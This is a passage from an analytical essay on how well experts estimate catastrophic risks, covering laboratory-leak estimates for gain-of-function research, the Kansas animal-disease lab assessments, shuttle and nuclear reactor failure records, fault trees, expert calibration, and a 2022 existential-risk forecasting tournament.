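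Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, dispute almost every step. They call the factor of 10 arbitrary. They think vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Quarantine works only if someone notices the exposure, and most laboratory infections have no known cause. The original 0.2% rate also comes from laboratories where many staff already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so adjusting for those measures counts them twice. Precautions inside a laboratory also do not help if a dangerous sample leaves it by mistake, as happened in three accidents at the CDC in 2014, when staff sent material out of containment wrongly believing it was harmless.

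Their statistical objection is the easiest to check. An absence of accidents, like the Moon's survival of cosmic rays, rules out only rates that would have made it unlikely. At 95% confidence, no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years rules out only rates above 3 ÷ 2,044, or about 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is barely below the 0.2% that Lipsitch and Inglesby started with. The true limit is higher, since many of those laboratories did not work on viruses.

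The reply also mistakenly gives Fouchier's estimate as one infection per 700,000 worker-years, which is his figure before he adjusts for vaccines and drugs. His final figure is one per ten million.

Fouchier is surely right that a laboratory with airtight cabinets and vaccinated staff is safer than an average one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agree that such measures should be given some weight. In April 2015, Fouchier (2015) answered a different critic in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*. He accepted that the factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that safety equipment could not stop someone from stealing a virus, but he did not revise his estimate.

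Lipsitch and Inglesby also cite Ord and colleagues' argument that a tiny probability estimate is only as reliable as the reasoning behind it. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's analysis is wrong, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000 a year (the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures), the combined risk is about one in a million a year. That is more than 30,000 times what Fouchier calculated. His estimate may be useful for comparing precautions, but it is not a reliable estimate of the probability of an accident.

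Fouchier also pointed out that natural influenza pandemics occur about every 30 years, a yearly chance of roughly 3%. By his estimates, laboratories add no noticeable risk to that. According to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, 14 laboratories were doing this kind of research on bird flu in 2017. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, those laboratories would add between 0.14% and 1.4% a year, or up to two-fifths of the natural risk.

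Fouchier also argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people and kill fewer of them. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that this would defeat a main purpose of the research, which was to learn which natural viruses might cause a pandemic. If only one ferret strain in four is dangerous to humans, the risk falls to a quarter of their estimate, but health officials who use the results to identify threats will be misled three times out of four. Fouchier's answer is that virologists can still learn from ferrets how airborne spread works. That is a benefit, though a more modest one than early warning, and Lipsitch and Inglesby would compare it with what the same money could achieve in safer research.

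Fouchier had declared that he worked in the field and held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby did not depend on the research, but they had already campaigned against it, and they wanted impartial assessors to settle the disputed numbers. The NIH hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, for a similar task. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports the firm's estimate that accidents in all American research of this type had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic each year. The NIH also funded the research, so the firm was not fully independent, but its conclusion was unfavorable to its client. Even its lowest figure is about 50,000 times the risk that 14 laboratories would pose if they were as safe as Fouchier claimed his was. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), two of the firm's staff, Ritterson and Casagrande, called for more research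 on how laboratory accidents happen.

### The risk assessments for a laboratory in Kansas

Congress had already tried a stricter form of outside review on a laboratory that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) wanted to build in Manhattan, Kansas. The laboratory would study animal diseases, including some that can kill people. Much of the debate was about foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads rapidly among cattle and pigs. An outbreak would ruin farmers without killing large numbers of people, but DHS faced the same problem of estimating how often a pathogen would escape.

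In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus leaked from old, damaged drains at Pirbright in England and infected nearby farms. People at the site had known about the damage but had not repaired it.

The Hagstrom Report's *Risk study on Kansas animal disease research facility still not definitive* says the review came about after the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned DHS's analysis of how the virus might spread. Congress then ordered DHS to assess the risks of the Kansas site, asked the National Research Council to evaluate the assessment, and withheld construction money until the Council had finished its evaluation.

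In November 2010 the Council's panel called the 417-page assessment "a solid starting point" but incomplete. The figure that attracted most attention was a nearly 70% chance, based on DHS's own assessment, that the virus would escape and cause an infection at some point in the laboratory's 50-year life (National Hog Farmer, *Congressional Report Criticizes Risks at Proposed Kansas Labco*, 2010). The panel considered an outbreak "more likely than not" (Lawrence Journal-World, 2010). Congress told DHS to redo the assessment.

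DHS published a new assessment in March 2012. KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012) reports that the estimated risk of the virus escaping had dropped from 70% to 0.1% (the headline mistakenly gives .01%), and that supporters of the project credited design changes. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) gives the new figure as 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. DHS had added up the risks from 142 ways the virus might escape, including tornadoes and earthquakes.

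The 70% was the chance of an escape that caused an outbreak, while the 0.11% was the chance of any accidental escape. Since not every escape causes an outbreak, the real drop was even larger than it looked.

As a rough check, at a rate of 1 in 46,000 per year, about 2,000 laboratories would together be expected to have one escape in the 22 years that Blacksell and colleagues studied. Far fewer laboratories handle live foot-and-mouth virus, and at least one of them, Pirbright, had an escape. A new building should be safer than Pirbright with its broken drains, but the claim that it is this much safer needs strong evidence.

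A second panel from the Council did not find that evidence. It called the new assessment a "substantial improvement", according to Lab Manager's *DHS Report on Risks of Proposed Kansas Biocontainment Lab Still Technically Inadequate*, but concluded that DHS had still not characterised the risks adequately. Members were blunter with reporters, and KCUR quotes the phrases "not trustworthy" and "inadequate for making safety decisions". DHS had also put off parts of its emergency planning until the laboratory was closer to opening, and the panel warned in its report, published by the National Academies, that some risks might therefore have been left out of the model.

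The panel did not decide whether the laboratory was safe enough to build. Its chairman, Greg Baecher, said this was a political question that depended on how much risk people would accept. The panel had no power to stop the project, and the government went on to build the laboratory. But Congress had withheld the money until the first review was done, so DHS could not skip it. The reviewers could also criticise the assessment without taking responsibility for the decision.

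### The American policy of 2026

The *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), issued on 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work that could seriously harm society and that either seeks to make a biological agent more dangerous or has a substantial risk of doing so. The definition covers seven kinds of change, such as making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. The policy also bans federal funding for life sciences research that involves countries or institutions the government considers a security concern.

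Research that merely has the potential for such a result can still receive federal money, but only after an "independent third-party review body" has assessed whether the project would become banned research. The body makes a recommendation, and the funding agency decides.

The funding agencies also set up the body, which weakens its claim to be a third party. Its members will be officials and specialists in subjects from microbiology to law enforcement. They must confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, but the policy does not specify who may dismiss them or which agencies the officials should come from. NASA's dominance of the Apollo quarantine committee shows why these omissions matter. As one safeguard, the body must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, so an agency that ignored them might have to explain itself.

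Before a proposal reaches the review body, researchers decide for themselves whether their work has dangerous potential and state their answer in writing. An official at their institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks it. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers answered no. A researcher or institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false answer.

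The definition of "potential" handles tail risks poorly. It covers results experts would expect with "a non-trivial likelihood" and leaves out those that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Researchers could reasonably say an experiment lacks this potential if they thought it had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a more dangerous virus. If that virus could kill 17 million people, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, even a one in 100 chance of escape would mean 17 expected deaths from a single experiment.

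The policy replaces one from 2024 and the earlier rules of 2012, 2014 and 2017. The old rules relied more on lists of pathogens, whereas the new policy is based on what an experiment might do to any pathogen. The old rules also let a government department fund work expected to make a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous, provided the department itself had reviewed the project. The new policy forbids such funding outright.

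Some objections that microbiologists raised in the earlier dispute apply here too. In 2015 Fouchier argued that most of the safety complaints about gain-of-function research were equally true of work on natural pathogens, and did not justify restricting one line of research. The Beijing escape partly supports him, since it involved ordinary SARS. But an altered virus might be worse than anything in nature, which is a reason to treat it differently. The new ban may also cover too much. Even Lipsitch and Inglesby, who wanted the 2014 pause, warned that "gain of function" can describe techniques that have nothing to do with pandemics. That pause applied to three types of virus, while the new ban covers every kind of biological agent, including those that attack only crops or livestock. The ban is limited by a requirement of serious harm to society, and the policy says that it does not prohibit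 the development of essential medical products. How much useful research it stops will depend on how reviewers interpret those phrases.

The ban does not cover laboratories that take no federal money, and according to the policy, stopping dangerous work everywhere in the United States would require legislation. The policy also exempts most purely computational research, although a government group will monitor the use of AI in biology.

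The policy is still being phased in. It gave the agencies until 18 October 2026 to establish the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance to research institutions. The institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review committees. An earlier executive order suspended federally funded research with dangerous potential, and that suspension remains in force until the agencies have issued their guidance and the new review system exists. Agencies that want to fund such research therefore have a reason to get the system working.

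## Space shuttles and nuclear reactors: predicted and observed failure rates

Nobody can observe Fouchier's laboratory long enough to check his claim that it would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. Space shuttles and nuclear reactors allow a better test of expert estimates, because experts gave both a very small chance of disaster and both then ran long enough for people to count the disasters. The accidents killed far fewer people than a pandemic might, but the experts reached their figures in familiar ways, by multiplying small probabilities together or trusting their own judgement.

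### Two estimates for the shuttle

The space shuttle carried astronauts into orbit from 1981 to 2011. On 28 January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people aboard died. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would mean expecting to lose only one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100.

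NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. At a constant risk of 1 in 100 per flight, the engineers' estimate, the chance of exactly two losses in 135 flights is about 24%. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is less than one in a million. The full record is therefore about 260,000 times as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers'. The 24 flights before the Challenger disaster all returned safely, a record only 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate as under the engineers'.

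Engineers disagreed about the chance that the shuttle's main engines alone would fail. Those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put it at 1 in 10,000, while NASA's own engineers said 1 in 300. The managers above the NASA engineers said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The consultant had the least at stake and gave the highest figure, although four estimates are too few to establish a pattern.

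NASA had better evidence than its managers used. Its range safety officer, responsible for protecting people on the ground, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets like the shuttle's two boosters. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature designs, that great care might bring it just below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably not achievable. NASA officials replied that the shuttle, unlike those rockets, carried a crew, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

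Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA needed a risk study because the shuttle was due to launch a space probe containing plutonium. The study found that about 1 in 40 solid-fuel boosters had failed, but NASA "decided to assume" a rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000. The Air Force complained that the risk levels were arbitrary and apparently followed the sponsor's wishes.

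In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list other estimates of the chance of losing a crew.

| Year | Chance per flight | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgement |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 | Failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | Risk model of some of the shuttle's systems |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar model, never published |
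| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk models, after the second loss |

The 1983 estimate relied more on past failures than the one from 1982, and came much closer to the final record.

Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was probably too low for the early flights. By 2011 NASA's safety office had recalculated the risk of past flights, using what it had learned in 30 years. A newspaper report quoted by collectSPACE puts the risk at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. Benjamin and colleagues give 1 in 12 for the first flight. On the newspaper's figures, the chance that the first 24 flights would all succeed was only about 7%. The analysts already knew how both shuttles had been lost, which may have made those dangers look larger than they were. Their figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights,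 but chance could easily explain why there was only one.

Experience alone did not make the shuttle much safer. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk hardly fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes. The risk fell in steps after the accidents, eventually by almost a factor of ten. However, Benjamin and colleagues report that when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's foam insulation, more debris hit the shuttle and the total risk rose by about 80%.

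NASA's analysts had once been too pessimistic. According to Jones, a risk assessment during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5%. NASA's administrator feared that the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and stopped the work. Six of the seven crews later sent to land on the Moon did so, and all seven returned home. Jones argues that this success taught NASA to distrust such calculations, and that the shuttle's designers then accepted dangers a proper analysis would have exposed. For example, the shuttle's crew sat beside the rockets instead of above them and had no means of escape. Jones may overstate the effect of one decision, since he also says NASA was under political pressure to make launches cheap.

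### How damaged seals became normal

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of each booster. The designers did not expect hot gas to damage the rings, but after some early flights engineers found that it had. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the second shuttle loss, the engineers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and let the flights continue. When they found more erosion, they treated it as something they had seen before. Each safe return seemed to confirm that they had a safety margin, so they accepted slightly worse damage the next time.

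In January 1985 a shuttle stood on its launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights. When it launched, hot gas got past the first O-ring in a joint and reached the backup. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the seals, but gave the work low priority because they thought such weather was unlikely to return to Florida. A month before Challenger's launch, NASA closed the joint's entry in its problem-reporting system.

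Engineers warned against launching Challenger in cold weather, but they had no test results showing how the seals would behave. Jones explains that NASA's procedures required quantitative data to cancel a launch. The engineers therefore had to prove the flight was dangerous, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

Managers thought they had a "safety factor of three" because the worst erosion was only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary load. The bridge is still standing, but its design has failed, and nobody knows how far the next crack will go. Engineers had also fitted a formula to past erosion, but some measurements were twice the predicted value and others were half.

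The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". People depart from a standard without harm and gradually come to see the departure as normal. Vaughan had expected to find that managers broke the rules under pressure to launch. According to Jones, she concluded instead that they had followed the rules and sincerely believed the risk was acceptable, which would make them complacent more than careless.

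Normalization also makes carelessness harder to detect. An outsider who compares a rulebook with an inspection log will find nothing wrong if the organisation has already relaxed the rulebook. Feynman found an example in the shuttle's main engines. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice that long without failure. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set a limit equal to the running time at which it had already found cracks. It also argued that a cracked blade was not a failure unless it broke. An inspector would have had to compare the new rule with the old one to see that the safety margin had gone.

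On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch, and during re-entry hot gas got in through the hole. The investigators said explicitly that the normalization of deviance had recurred. Foam may have come loose on every flight, although the original design did not allow for it, and NASA had come to treat repairing the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 a large piece had struck one of the boosters. Managers classified the incident as less serious than similar earlier ones and let flights continue.

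Vaughan contributed to the board's report, so the report is not an independent test of her theory. The board also noted that engineers had documented their growing concern about the O-rings before Challenger, but it found no similar record for the foam.

Feynman had compared the shuttle flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The board objected that the comparison makes sense only in hindsight, because a player knows that they might die, and NASA's staff did not think they were taking such a risk. That is a fair description of what the staff believed, but Feynman's main point was about evidence. Even at the time, a safe return from a flight with damaged seals did not show that the next would be safe.

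### Fault trees and the Rasmussen report

Nuclear engineers had tried to replace this kind of judgement with calculation. A reactor's core can melt if it loses its cooling, and may then release large amounts of radioactive material. Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the probability of such an accident from the failure probabilities of the reactor's parts. One of its main tools is the fault tree, which starts with an accident and traces the combinations of failures that could cause it.

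Suppose a reactor has two emergency pumps that share a power supply, and either pump can cool the core by itself. A small fault tree for the loss of cooling might look like this:

- No emergency cooling, if either of these happens (an OR gate):
  - Both pumps fail, which requires both of these (an AND gate):
    - Pump A fails: 1 in 100
    - Pump B fails: 1 in 100
  - The power supply fails: 1 in 100,000

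If the failures are independent, an AND gate multiplies their probabilities. For small probabilities, an OR gate roughly adds them. So

P(no cooling) ≈ (0.01 × 0.01) + 0.00001 = 0.00011,

or about 1 in 9,000 each time the reactor needs the pumps.

Now suppose that one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood. Both pumps will then fail about once in 1,000 times, and the total risk rises tenfold. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One happened at Fukushima in Japan in 2011, when a tsunami flooded the emergency power equipment of several reactors at once.

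In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full assessment of this kind, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen. It estimated the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), uncertain by a factor of five either way. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that before the study began, an official wondered whether they dared to attempt it "till we really know how". It also says that no regulatory report had ever met a more hostile reception.

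The Commission then asked a group of critics, supporters and newcomers, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study's stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. They blamed poor data, weak statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures. They also found the study so hard to follow that other experts could not review it properly.

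The study's methods could be arbitrary. For example, it estimated the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut down the reaction, would all fail. One rod failed about once in 10,000 times. If failures were independent, all three would fail once in a trillion times (10⁻¹²). If one failure in a hundred affected all three, they would all fail once in a million times (10⁻⁶). The study multiplied these two figures and took the square root, which gave one in a billion (10⁻⁹). Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

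Lewis and colleagues still thought fault trees were sound, and wanted regulators to use them more. The trees were good at showing which failures mattered most. For example, the study had traced much of the risk in one type of reactor to a faulty valve arrangement, which operators had already dealt with. They had less confidence in the total probability. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

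The nuclear industry partly agreed. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* argued that Rasmussen's average estimate was probably 12 times too high and at most four times too low, but that his error bars were 13 times too small.

### What a clean record can prove

When Lewis and colleagues wrote, no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt in several hundred reactor-years. They pointed out that this gave at best an upper limit on the risk. The limit is easy to calculate. Let p be the probability of failure in one trial. The chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

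(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred reactor-years without a core melt therefore rule out only risks above about 1 in 100 per year. Showing that the risk was no higher than Rasmussen's 1 in 20,000 would have taken 60,000 reactor-years without a melt. The shuttle's first 24 flights ruled out only risks above about 1 in 8, so they were consistent with the 1 in 10 that NASA later calculated. Supporting the managers' figure in the same way would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss.

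The rule assumes that the risk stays the same and that one trial does not affect another. If a machine is ageing or its operators are relaxing their standards, even a long record without failures may be a poor guide to the risk next year.

### Core melts from Three Mile Island to Fukushima

In March 1979, six months after Lewis and colleagues finished their report, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and three reactors at Fukushima melted down in 2011. Benjamin and colleagues count these as three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years up to the end of 2012, or about one per 5,000 reactor-years. That rate is four times Rasmussen's estimate, but just inside the range he gave.

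If Rasmussen's estimate had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more accidents in that time would have been about 4%. The record is therefore evidence against his estimate, though not decisive. It is much stronger evidence against the suggestion that he had overestimated the risk twelvefold. At one-twelfth of his rate, the chance would have been roughly 1 in 25,000. However, the suggestion concerned American reactors, and two of the accidents happened elsewhere.

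Other counts give higher rates. Rose and Sweeting estimate one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, which is just outside Rasmussen's range. Counting each melted reactor at Fukushima separately gives about one per 3,000, but a single tsunami caused all three melts, so they are not independent evidence. In *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, quotes the physicist Thomas Cochran's figure of one per 1,400. Cochran included other accidents that had damaged a core, so the definition of an accident alone can change the rate more than threefold.

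Defenders of nuclear power object that such counts mix very different reactors. Chernobyl's design was unlike Western ones and lacked their heavy containment building. Without Chernobyl, the count falls to two accidents. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of two would have been about 17%, even if the Soviet reactors' operating years stay in the total. Lewis and colleagues had also warned against treating reactors as alike, since Rasmussen's team had studied two in detail and applied the results to about a hundred. Many of the reactors they hadn't studied lacked an automatic pump shut-off that made a core melt ten times less likely in one type of accident. However, Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, allowed for differences in safety standards and still concluded with very high confidence that the accident record rules out the industry's predictions.

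Defenders also argue that reactors have become safer. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Five Years after the Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2016) surveys safety improvements since that disaster. The accident dates offer some support for an earlier improvement, since two accidents occurred in about the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the next 11,000. But even if the risk had never changed, there would be about a 17% chance of at least two of the three accidents happening that early. Rose and Sweeting found little or no sign that operators had learned from past accidents, but with so few accidents, learning would be easy to miss.

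A few more years without an accident will not show how safe newer reactors are. Suppose that 440 reactors, about the number in the world, run for 15 years without a core melt. Those 6,600 reactor-years would rule out only risks above 1 in 2,200 per reactor-year. The same number of reactors would have to run for about 136 years without a core melt to show that the risk is below 1 in 20,000. Until then, the case for newer reactors has to rest on their engineering and their record of smaller failures.

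### Learning from near misses

A fault tree predicts minor failures as well as disasters, so engineers can test its branches separately, as Ord and colleagues recommend. In the two-pump example, each pump should fail about ten times in 1,000 tests, with only a one in ten chance that both ever fail together. If the model were right, the chance of both failing together twice would be about 1 in 200. Engineers who saw this happen would have good reason to suspect a common cause long before the reactor needed its pumps in an emergency.

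Something similar happened with the system that shuts a reactor down in an emergency. During a test, staff at an American-designed reactor in Germany found that theirs would not work. Regulators counted this as one failure in 659 reactor-years. If each failure goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the chance that the system will be out of order when needed is

(1 ÷ 659) × (2 ÷ 52) ≈ 0.00006.

That was four or five times Rasmussen's estimate. One failure is weak evidence, but it bore directly on a number in the study and could be observed without a meltdown.

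Fault trees can also show how serious a near miss was. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of a plant whose staff find that one of its emergency pumps has been broken for some time. In the tree above, the chance of losing all cooling would have been about 90 times higher during that time (0.01001 instead of 0.00011), which an inspector who checked only whether an accident had happened would have missed.

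People can easily mistake a near miss for evidence of safety, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. Damage to the rings was far more likely if the engineers had misunderstood the joint than if they had understood it, so each new case of damage should have lowered the managers' confidence.

This kind of test works only for failures that someone has thought to include. Benjamin and colleagues argue that of the three core-melt accidents, only Fukushima came from a risk that the Rasmussen study had covered. At Three Mile Island, operators lacked the instruments to see what was happening, and at Chernobyl they took dangerous actions that no analyst had modelled. Williams, Ross and Nieberding, in *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, reviewed more than 50 failures, mostly of rockets and spacecraft, and judged that human errors mattered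 far more than faulty parts. In one failure, somebody typed a zero instead of a one in a rocket's software, and nobody caught the mistake in the checks. Such accidents, like the unexpected yield of Castle Bravo, expose a gap in the model that more precise figures for its parts would not have closed.

Benjamin and colleagues therefore want engineers to leave a margin in their estimates for risks they have missed. Before Challenger, the shuttle's real risk was about five times what a detailed assessment would have found. They put the ratio for reactors in 1975 at between four and ten. It was about ten for the Soviet Soyuz rockets, whose builders worked in a great hurry, but close to one for the American Delta, which reused proven parts of an earlier rocket. Multiplying by five or ten would have brought the shuttle engineers' estimate close to the real risk, but the managers' estimate of 1 in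 100,000 would still have been far too low.

Feynman found one part of the shuttle programme that treated small failures properly. A separate group tested the flight software as a suspicious customer would. When it found an error, programmers studied how the mistake had arisen to avoid repeating it. The group had found only about six such errors in the programme's history, and some managers had recently suggested cutting back the tests because they seemed unnecessary.

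## How accurately experts forecast catastrophic risks

It took 25 shuttle flights to discredit the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Psychologists can test experts faster by asking each one many questions and comparing the answers with what happens. They look for calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 events a 70% chance, about 70 of them occur.

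### Physicists' error bars and political predictions

Experts can be too sure even about things they measure. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements of physical constants with later, better values, and found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated uncertainty. Physicists can see the random scatter in their data, but they tend to allow too little for unnoticed faults in their instruments and methods.

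Political experts have done worse. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed deep disagreement about the cold war among respected analysts. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts and published the results in 2005. The experts did little better than chance and worse than simple extrapolation from past trends. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened. Bethe relied on a well-tested theory when he called igniting the atmosphere impossible, and political analysts have no such theory, so their record doesn't discredit his judgment.

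Some people forecast much better than others. In a tournament that American intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015, Tetlock and his colleagues picked out the most accurate 2% or so of their volunteers and called them superforecasters. Most were generalists, and they had shown their accuracy on questions that resolved within about a year.

### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

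Roger Cooke, a mathematician, devised a way to use experts' track records when they disagree. An analyst first asks each expert questions whose answers the analyst knows but the expert does not. The expert answers each question with a low, a middle and a high number, chosen so that the expert thinks there is a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the true value is lower.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected number | Expert A | Expert B |
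|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between low and middle | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Between middle and high | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The truth fell outside Expert B's range six times, when it should have done so about once. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. To find it, let N be the number of questions, s the share of answers that fell in each row and p the share that should have. The analyst calculates

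2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

and looks up the result in a standard statistical table (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom). Expert A gets 0.89, which corresponds to a score of 0.83. Expert B gets 15.0, which corresponds to 0.0018.

The analyst then multiplies each score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges were, since anyone can be right by giving very wide ones. If B scores 2 on this measure and A scores 1, their weights are 0.0036 and 0.83, and A gets 99.6% of the total weight. If A thinks a certain valve has a 1 in 100 chance of failing this year and B says 1 in 10,000, a plain average would be about 1 in 200, but Cooke's method gives almost exactly A's answer. Analysts often also set a minimum calibration score, which would exclude B.

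An outsider can use this method without following either expert's reasoning or considering how famous they are, but it works only if the test questions resemble the real one. Ten questions are enough to identify an expert who is repeatedly surprised by the correct answers, but too few to show whether an expert can tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

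In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock works, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 169 participants to forecast the risk of human extinction. Roughly half were superforecasters and half were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage.

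The Institute could pay people for accuracy on questions that would soon resolve, but it could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For distant events, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards participants for predicting one another's answers. It also offered bonuses for persuasive arguments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. AI experts put the chance of extinction caused by AI at 3%, and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. With eight billion people alive, those two figures imply 240 million and 30 million expected deaths. Kent guessed that people would accept about ten expected deaths from a collider, so even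 the lower figure, if there is good reason to believe it, would justify a great deal of precaution.

The gap between experts and superforecasters was largest for AI and smallest for nuclear war in percentage points, but the ratio between their forecasts was similar for both. The experts put the chance of extinction through nuclear war at 0.55% and the superforecasters at 0.074%, a sevenfold gap, compared with eightfold for AI. Participants who feared AI more also tended to fear engineered diseases and nuclear war more, so at least part of the gap seems to come from a general outlook rather than from specialist knowledge of AI.

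Few people changed their minds, although the Forecasting Research Institute was paying them to persuade one another. Some blamed the format, and participants later complained of hasty notes, replies that took more than a week and discussions with anonymous usernames. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But the Institute also failed in a longer and more personal attempt with 22 people who disagreed about AI, including worried specialists and Tetlock's kind of generalist. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They looked for events in the next few years that would bring their estimates closer, and the best one they found was expected to close about a twentieth of the gap.

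### What the first results showed

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields, and the small differences could easily have been due to chance. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked near the bottom of the tournament.

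They did badly on AI, however. The table shows the probabilities they had given to four results that AI systems achieved.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

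These four tests are closer to a single test, because one surprise, the speed of progress in AI, explains the results of all four. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. On green technology, the experts were further off than the superforecasters. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may simply have expected faster technological change in every field, which made their forecasts more accurate only where that change happened.

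Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen, and such rules do well on both. The median forecast of the whole group was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no sign that it beat the trend rule.

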